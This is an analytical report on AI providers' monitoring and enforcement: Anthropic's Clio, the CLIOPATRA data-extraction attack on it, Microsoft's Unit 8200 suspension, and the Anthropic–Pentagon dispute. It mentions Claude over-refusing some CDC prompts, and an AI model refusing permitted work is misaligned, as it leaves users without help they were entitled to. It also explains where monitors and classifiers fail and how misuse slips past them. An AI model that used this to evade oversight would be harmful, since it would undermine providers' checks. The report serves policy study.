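Four measures protect privacy in Clio's ordinary research runs. The model omits private information when it summarises a conversation and when it describes a cluster. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Another model then checks the descriptions and removes clusters that still contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private data remained in the final clusters.

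To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This accuracy at identifying topics may differ from the share of misuse Clio catches, because a lawful and an unlawful ranking of benefit claimants have the same topic.

Clio is cheap to run. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, analyzing 10 million conversations a day would cost about $4,900 a day.

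### Using Clio to find abuse

When Anthropic uses Clio for enforcement, it switches off two of the privacy protections: the minimum cluster size and the final check for private information. It can also trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see the results.

These runs revealed a network of accounts generating search-engine keywords on a single topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they amounted to coordinated abuse. Clio also found many accounts using the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and several reselling access to Claude without permission. Before the 2024 US elections, it helped staff find users writing campaign material, which Anthropic prohibited. Staff investigated before removing anyone, because Anthropic does not ban accounts based on a Clio cluster alone.

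All these abuses involved many similar conversations, which Clio is designed to find. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse, cannot establish a user's intent, and has no data on what happens outside the chat. If a town official ranked 200 applicants once a year, Clio would probably group the conversation into a large cluster about spreadsheets or case notes, where it would be hard to notice.

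The researchers also used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's other classifiers. They had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The classifiers missed many translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with CVs and job applications, possibly because the personal details in these documents made the requests look like attempts to track someone. Classifiers meant to detect banned scoring or emotion inference at work may make similar mistakes, because lawful personnel work is full of the same details.

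### What Clio has become

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In August 2026 the company presented a pilot programme that lets outside researchers study Claude usage data, and published the pilot's cluster summaries. External testers tried to identify users but could not.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) are less confident. They attacked a local copy of Clio filled with artificial medical chats and real chats from a public dataset, and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats. When their attack produced an answer, it was almost always right. They did not attack Anthropic's live system, and their success rate fell as the number of chats grew. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told them about several protections it was exploring, but questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice.

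The researchers argue that no number of filters is enough without a formal guarantee, meaning a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about any one person. They name another system, Urania, that has one. That might suit research on how people use chatbots, but it would not suit enforcement, because staff can't identify which account to close if the system hides every individual's contribution.

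### Why false alarms swamp the reviewers

In an invented example, users have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a day, and 100 of them are banned uses. A detector that catches 95% of the banned uses and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest would be respectable. It would find 95 of the 100 banned uses, but it would also flag about 50,000 harmless conversations.

A second check now looks at everything the first one flagged. It keeps 90% of the banned uses and only 1% of the false alarms:

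| Stage | Banned uses | Harmless conversations | Banned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 1 in 100,000 |
| After the first detector | 95 | About 50,000 | About 1 in 530 |
| After the second check | About 86 | About 500 | About 1 in 7 |

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each conversation, the first detector alone would require more than 500 full-time reviewers. Adding the second check would reduce that to six, but about 14 of the 100 banned uses would then go undetected.

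The result depends on the two checks not making the same mistakes. The second check must reject 99% of the harmless conversations that the first wrongly flagged, which are unusually hard to classify. If the first detector flags CVs because they are full of personal details, a similar model may well flag them too. If the second check kept half the false alarms instead of 1%, reviewers would still face 25,000 harmless conversations a day.

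A more independent check would use different evidence, such as the type of customer, how often the account sends similar requests, or links to accounts the company has already banned. The comparison by Tamkin and colleagues has a related weakness. They treated the model's ratings as correct, so they could find only disagreements between the model and the classifiers, not misuse that both missed.

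### Why context makes the errors worse

A better detector can reduce both misses and false alarms for sexually explicit text, because the text itself shows whether it is explicit. It may not do so for social scoring and emotion inference, because a lawful request and a banned one can have exactly the same words.

Suppose the 100 banned uses are all rankings of benefit claimants, and 20,000 other users ask that day for lawful rankings that read the same. A detector that flags 95% of the banned rankings will also flag about 95% of the lawful ones, or 19,000. If a second check uses only the text and keeps 90% of the flagged banned rankings, it will also keep about 90% of the flagged lawful ones, or 17,100. Even with no other false alarms, only about one in 200 of the conversations still flagged would be a banned use.

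Better training would not solve this, and a human reviewer who sees only the same text can't tell the two apart either. The provider would have to ask the customer, who may not answer truthfully.

### Where the provider cannot look

Under zero data retention, a filter can still check a request as it arrives, but the later stages of monitoring are impossible. Tamkin and colleagues confirm that Anthropic's safety runs left out certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. A company may have good reasons for wanting zero retention, such as protecting patients or trade secrets, but it also makes banned uses harder to detect.

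Business use in general gets less of this scrutiny. Tamkin and colleagues' published enforcement results came from individual users of Claude's free and paid chat service. Anthropic also ran Clio for safety on part of its "first-party API traffic", meaning requests from software whose owners bought access directly from Anthropic. That description seems to exclude access sold through cloud companies, which may themselves have a limited view of what their customers do. The employers and public bodies that Article 5 mainly concerns are more likely to use business contracts than personal chatbot accounts.

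A customer's application can also hide who is being assessed and how the results are used, even when the provider can read every prompt. Software for analysing staff might send each employee's calls separately, with a fixed instruction to rate "energy" from 1 to 10, and combine the scores on its own servers. The provider would see thousands of small requests from one software company, but not the employer, the employees or the final ranking.

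Providers also struggle to recognise work spread over several accounts or several companies' models. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that the users in the Peer Review case also seem to have used or tried a model from another American developer. Sharing leads, as OpenAI did over Kenya, helps only if at least one company has noticed something.

### The privacy objection

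People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' secrets. A provider that searches all of this for banned surveillance is itself conducting surveillance. Tamkin and colleagues accept that users may find Clio invasive, that someone could misuse such a tool to violate civil liberties, and that even aggregated results can expose a community. The experts they consulted also asked about government access to the data.

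Anthropic replies that a machine does most of the reading and that analysts see only broad patterns. It also restricts access, limits how long it keeps data, and does not let Clio analyse conversations by geography. This is a good answer for research into how people use Claude, because few users would be harmed if an analyst learned that many of them ask about elderly care.

The reply is weaker for enforcement, because a provider can't ban a broad pattern. Someone has to identify the account and usually read some of its conversations. In the example above, reviewers would open about 500 innocent conversations a day even after two good checks. Automated screening means reviewers read fewer people's chats, but it doesn't reduce the number of people whose chats the company scans.

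The European Commission's limit on general monitoring of deployers is hard to respect when a ban depends on context. To find out whether a town's ranking of applicants is lawful, the provider would need to know how the town uses it, and might have to examine the applicants' files as well. A stricter search for social scoring would therefore expose the personal information of the people the ban is supposed to protect. It seems more sensible for the provider to look for repeated patterns, ask the customer when something looks wrong, and let an authority with legal powers inspect case files.

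## Microsoft and the Israeli military's surveillance archive

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off part of the service it sold to Israel's Ministry of Defense. Journalists had reported that a military intelligence unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft acted under its contract, without opening any of the ministry's files. The case concerned general-purpose cloud storage and AI services rather than one AI model. Article 5 of the AI Act did not apply, because the Act does not ban storing phone calls and excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes.

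### The review that found no breach

Microsoft had already investigated the ministry once, after news reports earlier in 2025 described how the Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, in the war in Gaza, and employees raised concerns. That May, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken the terms of service.

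Microsoft said it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what happens in the ministry's government cloud, which runs on other companies' services. Neither limitation explains why the review missed the archive, which was in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. The review concentrated on whether the technology had helped to target or harm people, and an employee who knew only that the ministry rented a lot of storage could honestly have answered no.

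### The reports of August 2025

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. The reporters, Davies and Abraham, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers* (2025) summarises their main finding, that the unit used Azure to store and analyse millions of intercepted calls from Gaza and the West Bank.

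Intelligence officers could play the calls back and analyse what people said. A Guardian passage reproduced in Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military* puts the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes and gives the unit's informal motto as "A million calls an hour". Uncompressed telephone audio takes about 29 megabytes an hour, so 8,000 terabytes could hold about 280 million hours of calls.

Microsoft said that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store. On 15 August it announced a second review because, it said, the Guardian's allegations were more precise than the earlier ones. The law firm Covington & Burling would conduct the review with help from technical consultants.

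### What Microsoft checked

The second review produced a result in less than six weeks. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. The evidence included the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

The reviewers worked from Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records can show how much storage a customer rents, where it is, and which services the customer pays for. Emails with the customer may also reveal what a project is for. But the reviewers did not open the ministry's stored content, because Microsoft does not open customer content in this type of investigation. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June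 2026, confirms that Covington and the consultants did not open it either.

Microsoft therefore never established for itself that the files were recordings of civilians' calls. An Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek said the review had "determined" that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance, which is more than Smith had claimed. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* lists the files' unexamined contents among the questions the final report left open.

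Microsoft presumably knew well before August how much storage the ministry was paying for, but the figures became evidence of a breach only when outsiders explained what the storage contained. Smith acknowledged this when he thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which drew on sources with information Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments.

Microsoft has good reason for those commitments. Hospitals, banks and governments keep confidential files on Azure, and few would stay if Microsoft opened them whenever a newspaper made an accusation. Microsoft instead left it to the ministry, which can see its own files, to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms.

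Business records are much less useful against an ordinary employer. If each of the call centre's 60 agents spends 30 hours a week on the phone, a week of recordings takes up about 52 gigabytes. That is roughly 1/150,000 the size of the reported archive, too little for anyone reading Microsoft's invoices to notice.

### What the suspension achieved

Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services. The ministry still buys software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation, and Microsoft still helps protect Israel's networks against cyberattacks.

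The contract worked as a sanction, but slowly. Smith's announcement came 50 days after the Guardian's first report, and the unit seems to have moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that report. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment, according to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Microsoft's summary refers only to press reports that the ministry apparently planned to use a competing platform.

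The unit lost a supplier and some AI tools but probably kept the archive. A faster suspension might have disrupted the unit more, but Microsoft would have had to act on a newspaper's reporting before checking its own records.

Human rights groups wanted Microsoft to go further. Amnesty International pointed out that the company still supplied the ministry with products for security and military purposes. In a letter published in October 2025 and described in Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), Amnesty and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

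The suspension may also have had a side effect in a US court. The Yeshiva World's *Microsoft Cloud Restrictions Complicate U.S. Case Against October 7 Suspect* (2026) reports that a man accused of taking part in the October 2023 attacks on Israel has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings. The outlet links this complication to Microsoft's restrictions, but it is a weak source for a disputed point in a criminal case.

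### Which term the ministry broke

Microsoft says that its standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The acceptable use policy in its product terms, which covers all its online services, does not use those words. Its closest rules say that customers may not break the law or "violate the rights of others". The June 2026 summary cites this policy and a separate code of conduct for AI services, but does not identify which clause the ministry broke.

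The code is more specific, forbidding both "unlawful" surveillance and ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of a person through their personal data without valid consent. The second rule would be easier to use against an intelligence agency, which could answer the first by claiming that its country's law allowed the interception. But the code covers AI services, so Microsoft presumably had to rely on the general policy for the storage itself.

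Read literally, the consent rule would also stop police from using Azure's AI to analyse a judge-approved wiretap. The rule has no exception for law enforcement under judicial oversight, unlike the code's rule on inferring sensitive information about people. Microsoft sells AI services to defence ministries, so it must be reading the consent rule more narrowly or enforcing it selectively.

A general term such as "the rights of others" lets a provider act against uses that its lawyers did not foresee, but it gives customers much less warning. After the inquiry, Microsoft promised to make its human rights governance clearer and more predictable for customers.

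### Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services

Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct binds everyone who builds on the company's AI services, including the OpenAI models it sells through Azure. The code, whose version 2.0 is dated 1 April 2025, replaced separate codes for generative AI, face analysis and synthetic speech. Microsoft designed it partly to match the EU AI Act.

The code bans social scoring and "predictive profiling" that would lead to unfair, unfavourable or harmful treatment of people. Unlike Article 5, it does not require that the data come from an unrelated context or that the treatment be disproportionate. The town official who ranks grant applicants and sends inspectors to the 30 most suspicious would probably violate the code even if she used only their income and household details. On a literal reading, a bank that refuses a loan because of an ordinary credit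 score would too.

Microsoft's rule on scoring people, unlike OpenAI's, applies only if the scoring would lead to bad treatment. Microsoft's version makes more sense but is harder to enforce, because the company would have to find out what happened to the people with bad scores.

The code bans any attempt to infer people's emotional states from their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial expressions or speech patterns. The ban applies beyond work and education and has no medical or safety exception. A call centre that uses Azure's AI to detect anger in customers' voices would break the code, though Article 5 allows this. Inferring emotions from plain transcripts may fall outside the code's ban, as it probably falls outside Article 5.

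### Approval in advance

Microsoft used to control access to OpenAI's models more tightly. Its 2024 *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, since replaced by the current code, required every customer to register, obtain approval and stay within the use cases they had declared. A firm that registered a tool for summarising calls and then used it to rank staff would have broken that rule, whatever the ranking was for.

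The current code no longer contains the clause on declared uses. It requires registration and approval only for "Limited Access" services. Microsoft may also approve customers for modified abuse monitoring, which, like zero data retention, can leave less data to inspect later.

Microsoft also has an internal check: in a 2024 version of its staff guidance, it tells employees to report "Sensitive Uses" of AI to its Office of Responsible AI and follow the advice they receive. This can stop a bad project before it starts, but only if the staff who deal with the customer recognise the use as sensitive and want to report it.

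### The power to suspend

The product terms set a low standard of proof for AI services. Microsoft may limit a customer's access if it has a "reasonable basis to believe" that the customer has violated the acceptable use policy or the code. Under the code, violators may lose access at Microsoft's sole discretion. This helps explain how Microsoft could act on invoices and emails without opening any recordings.

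For breaches of the acceptable use policy in general, Microsoft may suspend a service only as far as reasonably necessary and must normally give reasonable notice. Disabling selected subscriptions fits that limit better than cutting off the whole ministry would have. But notice gives a customer time to move its data.

Microsoft may also run automated classifiers on its AI services to look for violations. The classifiers might flag a request to transcribe or translate an intercepted call. The same clause gives no permission to scan recordings that a customer only stores.

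Anyone can report a suspected violation through an online portal. Microsoft asks for any evidence of the abuse and, if possible, information returned by the AI service. A software developer could supply that, but a refused grant applicant or a Palestinian whose calls were in the archive could not.

### Employees who may have known more

The Microsoft employees who worked on the project were best placed to question it. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior figures at the company came to suspect that some staff in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were reservists in it. According to the Guardian's sources, the inquiry examined whether staff in Tel Aviv had felt torn between the company and the military after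 the October 2023 attacks.

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli business would leave. Local media connected the departure to violations of the company's code of ethics, and several other managers reportedly left too. Microsoft's summary of the inquiry, published the following month, does not mention any of this.

*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, attributes Microsoft's action to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, not to staff criticism or whistleblowing. The company's internal channels did not prompt the action, but the journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so some insiders evidently took their concerns to reporters.

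Several of the reforms Microsoft announced in June 2026 address this problem. Employees can now use a dedicated portal to report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish. Microsoft is also reviewing how it manages staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments, which could plausibly prevent an employee in Tel Aviv from telling headquarters what a project involves. The other changes are stricter human rights checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of sensitive work, and more guidance for staff on acceptable use.

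None of the reforms would let Microsoft look inside customers' files, so it will still depend on people who know what a project is for. The same difficulty had already come up in the United States. In February 2026 the Guardian reported, based on leaked documents, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, had greatly increased its use of Microsoft's cloud. Higher cloud use could mean surveillance or just more email and paperwork. Reuters' *Microsoft says it does not 'think' US ICE uses firm's tech…* (2026) quotes the company's cautious reply. Microsoft said it supplied ICE with productivity and collaboration tools.

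### Google, Amazon and Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon may have no comparable power to suspend Israeli customers. In 2021 they agreed to supply cloud services to the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus. Leaked documents reported in October 2025 indicate that the contract bars them from restricting how government agencies, security services and military units use these services. According to the Guardian extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*, the companies can't suspend or withdraw access even if Israel breaks their terms.

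*No Restrictions and a Secret Wink*, a +972 article republished by The Wire, reports that a company that cut off access anyway would face a lawsuit for breach of contract and heavy financial penalties. The companies reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept these conditions. Microsoft has separate agreements with the Israeli government and military.

The documents also describe a secret warning system. If one of the companies gives Israeli data to a foreign court or investigator and is barred from saying so, it must alert the Israeli government with a signal hidden in a payment. The customer could therefore learn of a confidential request from an authority investigating a banned use.

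Both companies denied evading legal obligations. Google had earlier told The Intercept, in a statement reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services*, that ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It added that the contract was not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. Amazon Web Services declined to comment for that article.

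Google's statement does not contradict the leaked terms, because a ministry can accept a usage policy that the provider has promised not to enforce by suspending service. Google could still object to a breach or refuse to renew the contract, but it could not do what Microsoft did in September 2025. It may also struggle to discover a breach. Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* quotes the legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who criticises Google for acknowledging that it could not screen how Israel uses the service. He argues that the UN's non-binding guiding principles on business and human rights clearly require companies to make such checks.

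If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon and Nimbus covers them, another newspaper investigation might not lead to a suspension. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, sees Microsoft's decision as a sign that large technology companies are increasingly able to limit surveillance by states. They can do so only while they keep the right to say no, and a government with a large enough contract can get them to give up that right, or can refuse use limits outright, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Microsoft's promise of stricter checks before it signs national security contracts could matter more than its right to suspend service, if it is willing to lose the sale.

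## Anthropic and the Pentagon: use limits a government customer refuses

Microsoft's contract allowed it to suspend a military customer. Anthropic's terms for the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted both limits removed. When Anthropic refused, the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using Claude in its systems. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about that label, under different laws. The EU's bans would not have settled the dispute, because the AI Act does not cover purely military or national security uses.

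### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had access, through other companies' platforms, to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always contained the two limits.

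The limits did not seem to trouble the Pentagon at first. After 18 months of vetting, it cleared Anthropic to support top secret projects, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

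Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to justify together, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

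The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) pointed out in March that a firm could then have lost its defence work for running a customer service chatbot on Claude.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day.

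### The two principles

The government holds that elected authorities should decide, within the law, what the military may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto. This argument is serious because voters can't replace the board of an AI company as they can a president or a member of Congress, and another supplier might insist on limits that Anthropic's supporters would dislike.

There is also a practical worry that commanders can't easily rely on a tool if its supplier might object halfway through an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the same case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position. He accepts that a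 company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor reserving control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on.

Anthropic holds that a supplier may decline uses it considers unsafe or abusive. Its argument on weapons is mainly that Claude can't yet do the job reliably and a mistake could kill people. Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, requiring uses to be lawful is a weak limit, because a use may be legal only because legislators never considered it. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

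The two principles conflict less than the public row suggests, because a company can insist on conditions for its product and a government can decline to buy it. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government could simply not buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon replied, in the California case, that ordinary purchasing decisions would not address the use of Claude as a component in other contractors' products. The lawsuits are therefore about what the government may do, beyond not buying, to a supplier that refuses its terms.

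### Who could check the limits

Anthropic had almost no way to find out whether the Pentagon was following Anthropic's limits. Once it delivers the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it has no further role in the deployment and cannot see prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a safeguard that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

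Suppose an analyst asks Claude Gov to combine the travel bookings, phone locations and social media posts of 50,000 Americans and pick out likely protest organisers. The prompt, the answer and any risk scores stay on the government's network. The contractor that runs the platform may notice, but the government is its customer, and its staff may not be free to discuss classified work. The 50,000 people would not know. Anthropic would probably need a leak to find out, whereas Microsoft could at least consult its own invoices and emails about the Israeli archive.

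An inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances would be better placed to review the prompts. Either could ask for those with the highest risk scores and check whether each had a legal basis, and Anthropic would not have to see any secrets. But these reviewers would apply the government's view of what is lawful, and they could enforce Anthropic's stricter limit only if the contract still contained it.

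The other option is to train the model to refuse. A built-in refusal works on a classified network without anyone monitoring its use, but it also blocks legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. A model also can't reliably determine whether an analyst has a warrant.

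The Pentagon would have some chance of finding such refusals in advance, because it and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use. Anthropic does not supervise the tests.

### The operation in Venezuela

Little is established about what Claude has done in military operations. The Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to an April appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The best-known example is the operation of 3 January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The court's later opinion mentions media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a software contractor, about its technology's role in that operation, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case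 Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed summary of the opinion on the little-known site Bot Mutiny.

The evidence in the California case is weaker. Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or the operation's legality or morality. Anthropic is not known to have tried to stop the use. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and Anthropic suggested in the appeals case that the episode was a misunderstanding.

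It is also unclear how the executive knew. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so the information must have come from outside its monitoring, perhaps the contractor or the press.

In his memo, Michael cited the question as a reason to doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. That sets a bad precedent for checking use limits on classified networks. If a provider can't see how the customer uses its model, asking the contractor is one of the few checks it has left, and other suppliers may now decide it's safer not to ask.

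### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It then published a description of the agreement and some of the contract's wording, which it amended in early March. OpenAI listed three excluded uses, on paper one more than Anthropic had insisted on: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit systems.

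OpenAI's published contract wording is looser than the list. It allows the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. It excludes autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control, so a change of policy could in principle narrow the exclusion. The original surveillance clause mostly referred to existing law. The March amendment was firmer, stating that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying commercial data about them. The word "intentionally" still leaves room for surveillance that collects Americans' data as a by-product.

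OpenAI told critics that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. It also said it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the limits. These terms help if the rules change, but not if the two sides interpret the same rule differently. The Pentagon's lawyers will normally decide first whether a use is lawful, and OpenAI may never learn that the question came up.

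OpenAI has stronger arrangements for checking use than Anthropic had. It says it supplies the models only through the cloud, not for installation on devices such as drones. It runs its own safety filters and has engineers with security clearances involved in the work. The filters could catch the analyst's request about 50,000 Americans, which Anthropic would never have seen. A lawful and an unlawful request can look the same to a filter, but a cleared engineer could at least ask about the request, though the public would probably not hear the answer.

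In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of the messaging about it "straight up lies". Six days later Anthropic published his apology for the tone, in which he said the memo did not reflect his considered views. He also said that even OpenAI had called the deal confusing. The memo came from a competitor on the day it lost the same customer, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. In the wider dispute, the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity.

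### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. The California court blocked the government's measures on 26 March while it considered the case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. It was reluctant to spare one company a financial loss by managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

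The final rulings came a month apart:

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
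| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Harmless, if it was an error at all |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that most of the government's technical case was no longer supported. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic lacks access to deployed models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. That left the government arguing that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to tamper with a future version. Lin saw no sign that a company openly arguing over contract terms was about to commit sabotage.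 She also found that the Pentagon had not shown that it had considered less drastic measures, which the law requires.

Her ruling did not clear Anthropic for military work. The designation under the 2018 law remained in force, and Michael announced on 3 September that the company was still a designated supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

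The D.C. Circuit upheld that one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good or bad reasons. They did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic argued that it has no remote off switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

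The majority's concern about training is reasonable, but it applies to every AI developer. Even if nobody can alter today's model, the developer could train next year's differently, and testing may not reveal everything a developer has trained a model to do. The concern seems to apply particularly to OpenAI, which says it can also update the filters between the Pentagon and the model. Anthropic differed in refusing to accept "all lawful uses".

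Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly concluded in her dissent that "manipulate", read alongside nearby words in the statute such as "sabotage", covers deliberate, deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being labelled a threat. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, draws on her argument and calls the law, as the majority reads it, a potentially coercive tool.

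The majority's reading gives suppliers a reason to avoid the safeguards most likely to work. A clause does little to restrict the customer if the supplier can't monitor or enforce it. Training the model to refuse mass surveillance works on a classified network, but the Pentagon can more easily describe that safeguard as manipulation that denies the model's function. A supplier could reduce that risk by disclosing every trained refusal and letting the Pentagon test for it, though the majority's definition has no exception for disclosure.

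### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

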